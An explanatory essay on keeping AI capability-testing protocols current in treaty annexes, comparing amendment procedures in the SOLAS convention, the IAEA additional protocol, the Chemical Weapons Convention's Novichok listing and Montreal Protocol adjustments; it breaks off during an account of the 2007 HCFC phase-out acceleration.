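# Keeping AI testing protocols in treaty annexes up to date through technical bodies and simplified amendment

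## Testing protocols in treaty annexes and the legal ways to change them

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, called its parties, under international law. In treaties that regulate a technology, the main text often sets out general duties and creates institutions, while annexes contain technical details such as lists of chemicals, measuring methods, equipment standards and test procedures. These details go out of date faster than general duties, so negotiators often give annexes their own, easier amendment rules. Arms control, environmental and merchant shipping treaties have used such rules for decades, with mixed results.

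The same problem would arise in any agreement that limited what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be able to do. Suppose governments agreed on a red line, meaning a capability or use that the agreement forbids, such as the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. An inspector would still have to decide whether a particular AI model had crossed that line. The parties would therefore need a threshold, the measured value at which the red line counts as crossed, and a testing protocol, the written procedure for the tasks, number of attempts, scoring and reporting. No treaty with an AI testing annex is in force, so arguments about how to keep one current rest on precedent from other fields and on how evaluators test models today.

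### Why the protocol matters, and why it ages

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and nobody can yet tell what it can do just by inspecting the file. Testers find out by giving it tasks. The results depend on the model and on the instructions testers write, the tools they supply, the number of tries they allow and the computing time they pay for. Elicitation means making these choices to bring out what a trained model can do.

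Evaluators can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. Weak elicitation hides abilities the model has. Overfitted elicitation, where testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, gives a score the model would not reach on fresh questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide for outside testers, warns of "significantly misestimating what a model can do". The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends tuning on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 percent, and reporting results only on the rest.

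A September 2026 result illustrates the size of the effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on it with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier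 work stays usable.

These are each harness's best scores, and they come from different settings for how long the model reasons. The gap is only slightly smaller when both harnesses use the maximum setting, with 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 98.6 percent on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, the model still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, had already reported a threefold gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from retaining reasoning and condensing context.

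ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games and measures nothing dangerous, and scores on other tests may depend much less on the harness. But if a treaty set its threshold at 80 percent on a test as sensitive to the harness as this one, Astra would be legal under one harness and forbidden under the other. The choice of harness would then matter as much as the threshold in deciding what the treaty bans. The harness is also easy to overlook. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets (including TNW) compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the standard harness.

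A testing protocol becomes outdated because its drafters can include only the elicitation methods they know. If testers later find a setting that triples a model's score, the old procedure still produces the low score, and a model that has crossed the red line can pass. Tests also become less useful when their questions leak into training data, which inflates scores, or when every strong model gets nearly full marks, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

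Freezing one procedure to keep results comparable doesn't solve this. The network's guide recommends always keeping scoring the same across models, but not always prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. ARC Prize will now publish both numbers. A treaty could do the same, but it would still have to specify which number counts against the threshold.

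### What consent means, and what an annex changes

A state takes on a treaty obligation by consenting to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the rules on consent, and *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping), describes the usual forms. For most multilateral treaties, a representative's signature alone does not bind the state. The state must then ratify the treaty by completing whatever its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and depositing a formal document. This two-step practice dates from a time of slow communications, when governments wanted to be sure that a distant envoy had not exceeded his powers. It survives largely because it gives governments time to pass the necessary laws.

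Unless a treaty sets its own amendment rules, the Vienna Convention's default rules apply. All parties must agree on the new text, or two thirds of those voting if it is adopted at an international conference, and the amendment then binds only the parties that accept it. A simplified amendment is any procedure that changes part of a treaty without each state ratifying the change. States consent to such changes in advance by joining a treaty that contains the procedure.

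A rule in a treaty annex can be as binding as one in the articles, and how easily it can be changed depends on the treaty's amendment clause. Under Article I of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974), the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships, the annex is an integral part of the convention, and a reference to the convention is also a reference to the annex. The first chapter of the annex, which covers general provisions such as surveys and certificates, is as hard to amend as the articles, while the remaining, more technical chapters are easier to amend. Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to decide which provisions should be easy to amend. They would presumably make the red line hard to amend and the testing protocol easy, while the threshold could go in either group. Yet as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, changing the protocol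 can move the effective limit as far as changing the threshold, so a government that guards the threshold closely has reason to watch the protocol too.

Treaties commonly use five routes for changing an annex. These routes differ in who can block a change, whom the change binds and how soon it can take effect.

### Amendment with ratification

Under the traditional route, an amendment takes effect once a set share of the parties, often two thirds, ratify or otherwise formally accept it. It then binds only those that accepted. A state that dislikes the change can stay out by doing nothing. Under a two-thirds rule, if more than a third of the parties do nothing, the amendment never takes effect for anyone, though most of them may have no objection and only lack parliamentary time. No rule sets a minimum time, because the pace depends on when the last required ratification arrives.

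Treaty amendments can fail because too few states accept them, as happened repeatedly in shipping. States adopted amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. According to IMO, none of them gathered enough acceptances to enter into force, and in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included them all. Part of the problem is that when an amendment needs acceptance by a fixed share of the parties, the number of acceptances required grows as more states join. The 1974 convention needed only 25 states to enter into force, provided that they held half of the world's merchant tonnage. By May 2016 it had 162 parties, so an amendment that required acceptance by two thirds of them would have needed 108 acceptances.

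### Tacit acceptance

The 1974 SOLAS convention adopted tacit acceptance, which reversed the earlier rule by counting a state's silence as consent. An amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the steps for the technical chapters. A government sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to the convention may take part, even if it is not a member of IMO. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present. States then have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the same majority chooses. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make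 up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends.

These periods set the minimum update latency, the time from the first formal proposal to the day the change binds. The total is two years with six months of circulation, a year for objections and a six-month wait, or three years with the default objection period. IMO's figure of 18 to 24 months is consistent with counting from adoption. Under the earlier procedure, amendments could fail to take effect at all. States have since amended SOLAS 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times.

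A party that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, and one that only needs more time can exempt itself for a year, or longer if the committee allows it. The other parties must still honour the certificates of a temporarily exempt party's ships, but they no longer have to honour those of an objector's ships on the matters that the amendment covers. This looks like the most useful detail of the article for AI, because a testing annex could let a state refuse a new protocol while freeing the others from accepting that state's test results.

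### A majority decision that binds everyone

Some treaties go further and let a majority change the rules for all parties, including those that voted against. An outvoted state has to comply or leave the treaty. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has a procedure of this kind that is often used, but such procedures are rare among environmental agreements, and their terms vary. Under the agreement on the Global Crop Diversity Trust, an amendment enters into force for every party once two thirds of them ratify it, so the pace still depends on national parliaments. The Abidjan Convention on the marine environment of West and Central Africa doesn't require ratification, so little besides the treaty's notice and waiting periods can delay a change, and only a minority large enough to defeat the vote can block it.

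States with a great deal at stake seldom agree to be bound by amendments they oppose unless they have some protection. Amendments to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, can bind a party that opposed them, but the Original Parties, the three nuclear powers that negotiated the treaty, each hold a veto. The states whose companies build the strongest AI models would probably ask for a veto too. If they got it, amendments could be imposed on every party except the states whose models the treaty was mainly about.

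### Incorporation by reference

A treaty can also refer to an outside document instead of reproducing it. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, a chapter-by-chapter overview of the convention, lists many cases. Lifeboats and life jackets must meet a separate Life-Saving Appliance Code, and dangerous cargo must be carried under a code that IMO constantly updates. Negotiators can also make only part of a document binding. In the port security code, part A is mandatory and part B is guidance on how to comply with it.

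The effect of a reference depends largely on its wording. If it names a particular edition, a new edition changes nothing until the parties amend the reference, subject to all the limits of the ordinary amendment rule. If it refers to the document "as amended", a revision binds every party to the treaty as soon as it takes effect under the issuing body's rules. The power to block a revision then lies within that body, and its revision cycle sets the minimum time for a change. A state outside the body can acquire duties it had no part in writing, so governments tend to want a vote on the document or a fixed edition.

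Existing guidance on AI, such as the network's, would make a poor rule if a treaty annex simply referred to it in its present form. The network's document is written as advice, calls its own percentages a rule of thumb, and leaves tests of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) largely to other documents. Somebody would have to turn it into a procedure that two laboratories could carry out in the same way.

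### Delegation to an executive organ

On paper, the quickest way to update an annex is to let a standing body amend it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes, and since 1997 it has offered states a Model Additional Protocol that widens what they report and where inspectors may go. Annex I lists nuclear-related activities that a state must declare, such as making centrifuges, and Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export it must report. Under Article 16, as the US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains, the agency's Board of Governors can amend both lists on the advice of an expert working group open to all IAEA members. The change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, and Mayhew (2023) adds that it applies automatically to every state's protocol. States do not ratify the change and have no period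 in which to object, so a state that opposes it has to win its argument in the working group or on the Board, which includes only some IAEA members at any one time.

Yet 25 years after the Board approved the model text, the annexes still described the nuclear industry of the 1990s. The drafters of Annex II had copied an export-control list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, and according to Mayhew they did so simply to avoid negotiating a new one. The suppliers have since amended their own list at least 13 times, while the copy in the protocol stayed the same. Had the drafters referred to the suppliers' list as amended, the protocol would have kept up, but the suppliers would then have set reporting duties for countries outside their group. The obstacle was getting someone to propose a change, not the four-month rule. A government that would have to collect more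 declarations from its own industry has little reason to propose one.

The IAEA case is also milder than an AI testing annex would be, for two reasons. Its annexes determine what a state reports, whereas an AI protocol would help determine what a state may build. The United States also accepted the automatic clause in an agreement that lets it refuse access wherever it sees direct national security significance, and that right may make a government more relaxed about how the lists change.

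### What easier amendment does to the membership

The best count of how often states agree to easier amendment routes comes from environmental treaties. Of 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015, 335 contain at least one amendment procedure, for a total of 491 procedures. Legal scholars have sorted these into four types. Under a hard veto (about a third), nothing changes unless every party consents. Under a soft veto (20 percent), any party can block adoption, but once a change is adopted, a state may stay out of it. Under a soft majority (39 percent), a qualified majority can adopt a change and other states may stay out of it. Under a hard majority (6 percent), a qualified majority can adopt a change and other states can avoid it only by leaving the treaty. More than half of all procedures therefore give each state a veto over adoption.

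The type of amendment clause is correlated with how often a treaty is amended. By 2015, agreements with a soft majority clause had been amended 2.75 times on average, compared with 0.87 times for those with a hard veto and 0.10 times for those with no amendment clause. This does not prove that the clause causes the amendments, since states that expect to revise a treaty often will take more care over the rule for revising it. Soft majority rules make up 53 percent of the procedures that apply only to annexes.

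Most procedures that loosen the veto do so by letting reluctant states opt out, which splits the membership into groups with different obligations. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 substances, and its parties have since added many more. At the time of one scholarly count, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11. Even a few opt-outs can leave the old version in force between most pairs of states. A treaty among six states creates duties between 15 pairs. If two of the six reject an amendment, the old version still governs nine of the 15 pairs.

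This kind of split is tolerable for pollutants, since each ban does some good by itself. A testing protocol, however, is meant to give every party the same result for the same model. If half of the parties tested Astra with the standard harness and the other half with its developer's own, they would disagree about whether the developer had broken the treaty, and each side would be right under the version that bound it. Opt-outs would therefore do more harm to an AI testing annex than to most annexes. Vetoes would slow changes to the annex, but the biggest powers seem to prefer them. Environmental treaties that include the United States or Russia lean towards the hard veto, while those that include China lean towards the soft majority. However, China has joined fewer agreements, and mostly large ones, which tend to have soft-majority clauses anyway.

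## How Novichok agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not let states opt out of changes to its list of chemicals. They can object before a change takes effect, but it then applies to every party from the same day. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention. Its member states first changed the list in November 2019, 20 months after an attacker in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that was not on it.

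### The list and the general ban

OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which is part of the convention, divides the listed chemicals into three schedules and sets out the criteria that states weigh when they place a chemical in one. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that either have been developed or used as weapons or are close to such weapons in structure or toxicity. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, because they are toxic enough to serve as weapons or are needed to make them, but that industry does not produce in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers risky chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities.

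Listing a chemical brings it under routine checks, which are strictest for Schedule 1. A state may produce or handle Schedule 1 chemicals at one small production facility, at one facility for protective purposes, and at others for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must describe each facility to the OPCW, report every year on past and planned work, notify the OPCW of transfers to other countries, and admit inspectors.

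The Convention's ban applies whether or not a chemical is on the schedules. Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

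Diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Because inspectors cannot observe intent, they check whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit their stated purpose. A tonne of nerve agent, for example, would contradict a laboratory's claim that it was only developing antidotes. The schedules identify the chemicals that the OPCW tracks routinely, but the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

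### The two procedures in Article XV

*Article XV Amendments* contains a hard procedure for amending the convention and an easier one for its annexes. Under the hard procedure, a third of the parties must first support holding an Amendment Conference. There, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. It then takes effect for everyone once all the states that voted for it have ratified it, so a slow parliament in any of those states can delay it indefinitely.

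All changes to the Annex on Chemicals qualify for the easier procedure, as do changes to the other annexes that concern only administrative or technical matters. The drafters excluded two sections of the confidentiality annex and the rules and definitions for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of a breach. They seem to have wanted the most intrusive powers to stay hard to change. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably want the same for rules on inspectors' access to the models themselves.

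The easier procedure starts when a state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, checks that the proposal qualifies for this procedure and examines its merits. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council must recommend adopting or rejecting it. Every party to the convention then has 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members, decides at its next session. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

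The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the SOLAS shipping convention, treats states that don't object to a change as having consented. A state that objects under SOLAS isn't bound by the amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection stops automatic approval and sends the change to a larger body, which can still approve it and bind the objector. If no state objects and every step takes the full time allowed, the procedure lasts about 360 days.

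### From Salisbury to a formal proposal

On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 study by Kelle for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes what followed at the OPCW, where Kelle had worked until 2019. The British government told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated, and Russia denied it. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any of the Convention's schedules. Governments and the press called it a Novichok, a name for a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed late in the Cold War.

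The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of experts who advise the Director-General on developments in science and technology, can recommend changes to the schedules but cannot formally propose them. In 2011 the Board considered reports of new Soviet nerve agents known as Novichoks but found nothing it could verify. The chemical structures in the open literature contradicted each other, and nobody had published reliable toxicity data.

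Little had improved by May 2018, when the Director-General asked governments for information for a new review by the Board. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent scientific papers and patents, some of which had already featured in political claims that Western countries had invented the agents. On 30 June, a second poisoning with the same agent occurred in nearby Amesbury, and one person died. The Board reported on 3 July and advised states to consider whether the schedules needed changing.

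A technical body for AI would probably have the same problem. Its members would know the published elicitation methods, but developers and security agencies may keep the best ones to themselves, so even a competent panel could be years behind if it depends on volunteered information. Some would withhold their methods for good reason. In the OPCW's discussions, delegates often worried that details about the agents would help others make them, and instructions for drawing dangerous capabilities out of a model carry a similar risk.

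Governments were also slow to start the procedure. Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft a change. According to Kelle, these governments did not fully understand that a member state had to submit a formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, more than seven months after the poisoning. Article XV's deadlines did not apply until then. The IAEA's reporting lists went out of date for a similar reason.

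### Two proposals and one gavel stroke

The Director-General and the Council kept to the timetable. The Director-General completed the evaluation 59 days after the proposal, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal. Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus but did not block it.

By then Russia had submitted a package of its own. The later decisions, reproduced in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), date it to 29 November 2018, a day earlier than Kelle does. The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal covered two families of molecules, each with a common structure and four parts that could vary widely. Kelle puts the number of theoretically possible members at about 300 billion, excluding variants that contain rings of carbon atoms. Russia's package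 had five groups, and the two that overlapped with those families covered just seven chemicals in total.

A broad family makes evasion harder because a chemist who alters one part of a molecule may still end up with a listed substance. Some of the chemicals in both proposals were already on Schedule 2 because an older family entry happened to cover them. But Russia complained that the families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity, and Kelle points out that officials without training in chemistry struggle to tell whether a substance belongs to a family.

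An AI testing annex could likewise describe a class of harnesses instead of naming one, such as any harness that preserves a model's reasoning between steps, and count the best score that testers obtain with any member of the class. The parties would then not need to amend the annex for each new harness in the class. They would have more to argue about, though, because they would have to agree on whether a given harness belonged to the class.

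The Director-General found that one of Russia's five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted the groups as a package, the Council voted on 25 February 2019 to reject all of them. On 9 April, with five days left in the objection period, Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. These objections sent both proposals to the Conference.

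The four sponsoring governments negotiated over the following months. Russia wanted to merge everything into one amendment, but the other three refused. Russia then dropped the disputed group and submitted a modified proposal in September. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, as two decisions with one stroke of the gavel. According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its additions.

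The final list therefore included chemicals unrelated to the Salisbury attack. Two of the families that Russia added came from United States Army patents of the 1980s, and nobody had linked them to Novichok agents. They may well belong on the list, and the Council had seen no obstacle to including them. But a state that can send a change to the next Conference can use the delay to bargain. In an AI treaty, a government could hold up a better testing protocol until the others accepted a test that its rivals' models were likely to fail.

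The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. Kelle gives 20 June, but 7 June is the OPCW's own date and falls exactly 180 days after the Director-General's notification of 10 December. The update took 600 days from the formal proposal. Without an objection it could have taken about 360, so the dispute added roughly eight months. The chemicals that may have been used in the attack came under routine checks 27 months after it.

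### What laboratories had to do next

The convention has no timetable for declaring work with newly listed chemicals. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, had to infer one from rules written for other situations. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) distinguishes cases by whether the state had already declared the facility and whether work with the new chemicals was already under way.

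Work already under way on 7 June 2020 could continue. If a state had never declared the facility involved, it had until 2 October to do so. If it had, it had until the same date to correct any details that had changed. The Secretariat could have required a 180-day pause after a correction, as it would for planned changes, but chose not to. States had to give 180 days' notice of work that had not yet begun. They also had to report transfers of the new chemicals between countries from 7 June.

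The new duties were not retroactive. Annual reports for 2020, due by the end of March 2021, had to cover the new chemicals only from 7 June. If inspectors found work with these chemicals before the reporting deadline, they would record it without legal consequences for the state. After the deadline, they would record undeclared work as an open issue and ask for a correction.

The listing seems to have brought chemicals into the convention's declaration system. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the OPCW's 2024 catalogue contains 2,236 chemicals that states have declared since 1997, including 84 that come under the new Schedule 1 entries.

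Updating domestic law can take longer than the international procedure. The Canada Treaty Series lists the changes as in force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date given by the OPCW, although Canada had proposed one of them. Under the Secretariat's guidance, each state is responsible for updating its own legislation, which may explain the gap.

An AI treaty would face the same questions whenever its testing protocol changed. Drafters could settle them in advance by stating in the annex how long developers have to comply and whether they may keep running a model in the meantime. Otherwise the treaty's staff would have to improvise answers, as the staff did here, possibly during a political dispute.

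### The agent the new list missed

In August 2020, about two months after the changes took effect, somebody poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and analysis of samples from Navalny identified a nerve agent that was still not on any of the schedules. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, will ever be complete.

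The convention's general-purpose criterion makes any toxic chemical used to harm a person a chemical weapon, whether or not the schedules list it. It therefore covered the agents used in Salisbury and against Navalny. In 2018 Britain could also accuse Russia of failing to declare an old weapons programme, even though the schedules did not include the Salisbury agent.

The criterion could not establish who was responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the convention's clarification procedure to put formal questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. The following month 55 states repeated the request. By the time of his study they had not gone further, for example by demanding a challenge inspection. He doubts that an inspection would have produced conclusive evidence, and it would have deepened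 the divisions among members.

### The Board's work on AI

The OPCW has begun to examine AI's effects on chemistry. Its Director-General established a 15-member temporary working group for 2025 on the recommendation of the Scientific Advisory Board. The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers software that plans how to make a chemical or predicts how toxic it will be, as well as laboratories that run with little human involvement. Such tools could help the OPCW recognise new threats that the schedules do not cover. They could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical.

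Several of the group's recommendations would help the OPCW look for threats beyond its schedules. One is to use AI to map chemicals related to known warfare agents and ways of making those agents from uncontrolled ingredients. Another is to draw up a list of signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual query patterns on platforms for planning chemical synthesis. None of the 16 recommendations would change the schedules or have the OPCW test AI models for dangerous abilities.

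The group, whose own mandate had lasted a year, also concluded that no single, time-limited assessment would be enough, given the pace of change. It recommended continued monitoring through staff assessments, expert meetings or focus groups of the Board. A body responsible for AI testing protocols would have more reason to be permanent, because it would have to follow the technology to keep a legal test working, and a temporary group's knowledge would be lost when it disbanded.

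### Could an AI red line have a general ban behind it?

Novichok agents were missing from the Convention's schedules for 23 years, but possessing them as weapons was illegal the whole time. A similar rule in an AI treaty would place a general ban on crossing the red line and treat the testing protocol as one way of detecting a breach. A model with the forbidden ability would then be illegal even if it passed the official test. Without such a rule, any model that passed an outdated test would remain legal until the parties updated the protocol.

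A model like GPT-6 Astra could be legal under one harness and forbidden under another. With a general clause, the higher score could count against the model without an amendment, so the dispute over which harness the annex should name would matter less.

An AI treaty cannot simply copy the chemical rule, because that rule depends on why a chemical is made. A factory may produce a poisonous chemical by the tonne for industry without breaking the convention. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a government that trained a model specifically to attack other countries' networks. It seems more likely, though, that a company would train a general model for ordinary commercial uses and the model would turn out to be able to attack networks as well, which the rule would not cover. If the treaty is meant to ban the ability, its general clause has to apply whatever the developer intended.

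That would expose developers to a risk that chemists don't have. A chemist with a permitted purpose and sensible quantities complies with the general ban, even if somebody later finds that the substance is more toxic than anyone knew. An AI developer could pass every agreed test in good faith and still be in breach a month later because a stranger found a better prompt. Many governments would refuse to sign on those terms, and I think that would be understandable.

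A milder version might be acceptable, in which a credible demonstration outside the protocol would oblige the state to suspend the model and allow a new test. The state would be in breach only if it refused or the new test confirmed the result. The parties would still have to decide who judges whether a demonstration is credible. If that judgment required a consensus of governments, the state with the model could block it.

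Proof would also be harder to obtain than in Salisbury, where the poison left traces that an OPCW team could collect and several laboratories could analyse independently. Evidence of an AI ability would usually be a record of a model completing a task. To confirm it, an outside tester would need the same version of the model with the same tools, and the company or government holding the model could refuse access or alter the model before the test. The dispute might then resemble the Navalny case, in which many states asked questions but had no means of making Russia answer.

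Even with a good general clause, an AI treaty would depend mostly on its testing protocol to detect forbidden models. The OPCW's routine declarations and inspections are based on the schedules, and the OPCW learned about the agents in Salisbury and Amesbury only after people had been poisoned. If an AI treaty relied on its general clause while its test went out of date, its parties would probably learn about forbidden models only after the models had caused harm.

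## Montreal Protocol adjustments, which bind every party

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The parties can change those limits by adjustment, a procedure that needs no ratification and has no objection period, so a government cannot delay a change by objecting before a deadline, as Russia did with the Novichok listings. A government that opposes an adjustment has to find allies at the meeting that decides on it, and if it loses, the adjustment still binds it.

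### The steps in Article 2(9)

Paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN staff who serve the protocol, gives the current procedure. An adjustment has to start from an assessment under Article 6. That article requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, using the work of expert panels. One panel studies the ozone layer, another studies the harm from extra ultraviolet light, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on substitutes for the controlled chemicals, including whether they work and what they cost. If a party then proposes a change, the Secretariat has to send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

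The parties must first try to reach consensus and may vote only if every effort fails. The proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies all parties of the result, and the change binds them six months later unless the decision sets another date. Any party may adopt stricter limits of its own.

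Under the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could jointly block a change. *The London Amendment (1990)* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced that requirement with two separate majorities, so either group of countries can block a change.

In an AI treaty, governments with leading AI companies might ask for a version of the 1987 rule, such as one that weights votes by computing power. A double majority could protect them even better. If only two states hosted the strongest developers, a majority of that group would require both of them, so each would have a veto.

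### How a revised coefficient changes a party's total

Adjustments can change the amounts and dates in the phase-out schedules, as well as the coefficients that convert tonnes of a chemical into a measure of harm. The protocol's original coefficient, the ozone-depleting potential, is the ozone destroyed by a kilogram of a substance divided by the ozone destroyed by a kilogram of CFC-11, a once-common refrigerant. Under Article 3, a party calculates its production, imports and exports for each group of substances by multiplying the tonnes of each substance by its potential and adding up the results. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

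In 1995 the parties lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The calculated consumption of a country that consumed 1,000 tonnes a year therefore fell from 700 tonnes to 600. This probably made little difference to how much a developed country could use, because methyl bromide has its own annex and each developed country's limits were percentages of its own 1991 consumption. If the new potential also applies to 1991, as a plain reading suggests, a country that used 1,000 tonnes that year could use 750 tonnes under a 75 percent limit with either value.

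A revision matters more when a group contains several substances, because parties use them in different proportions. In the invented example below, a party may consume half of its baseline, counting substances A and B together.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Potential of B | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Baseline: 1,000 tonnes of A and 1,000 of B | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 80 = 180 |
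| Limit: half of the baseline | 75 | 90 |
| This year: 200 tonnes of A and 1,000 of B | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Result | within the limit | over the limit |

The revision puts the party in breach even though it has not used more of either substance and its limit has risen too. A party that had halved its use of both substances would be exactly at its limit before and after the revision. Revising a coefficient therefore shifts the burden of compliance between parties depending on which substances they rely on, and a government whose industry relies on B would have a reason to dispute the science.

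### Substances that need an amendment

An adjustment cannot add a substance to the annexes or remove one. Under paragraph 10, such changes must go through the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. According to *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) by IISD, a research institute that reports on UN environmental talks, 186 of the protocol's 191 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment, 178 the 1992 amendment and 157 the 1997 amendment. Only 132 had ratified the 1999 amendment, so almost a third of the parties were still outside it eight years after governments agreed on it.

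Although adjustments are "binding on all Parties", they can only affect parties that have accepted the limits being adjusted. The 1992 amendment introduced limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of refrigerants, so the 13 parties that had not ratified it by 2007 presumably had no HCFC limits to adjust. The protocol puts pressure on such states by treating them as non-parties for the substances whose controls they haven't accepted, and parties must refuse to trade many substances with non-parties.

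Amending the protocol can take a decade. The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another family of refrigerants, in 2009. According to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), governments adopted the controls in Kigali in October 2016, and they took effect in January 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Proposals can also stall for lack of consensus, as one to bring nitrous oxide under the protocol did in July 2026, according to the trade site Refindustry.

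A few technical lists are easier to change than the schedules. One is the list of approved destruction technologies, which matters because a party may subtract the amount it has destroyed with them when it calculates its production. The parties can add a technology by an ordinary decision of their meeting, without an adjustment or an amendment. In November 2026 they approved one called steam plasma arc, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

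### The 2007 acceleration, from panel report to binding rule

HCFCs had replaced the more harmful chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and air conditioners, and governments always meant them to be temporary. Under the 1995 schedule, developing countries would freeze their HCFC consumption at its 2015 level in 2016 and stop using HCFCs in 2040. A country that expanded its use before 2015 would have received a larger allowance.

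In 2006 the parties asked TEAP to assess further measures to protect the ozone layer, with a focus on HCFCs. Six proposals for a faster phase-out followed. Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius and the United States each submitted one, Argentina and Brazil submitted one jointly, and so did Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. Under the six-month rule, proposals had to reach the parties by mid-March 2007, because the meeting opened in Montreal on 17 September.

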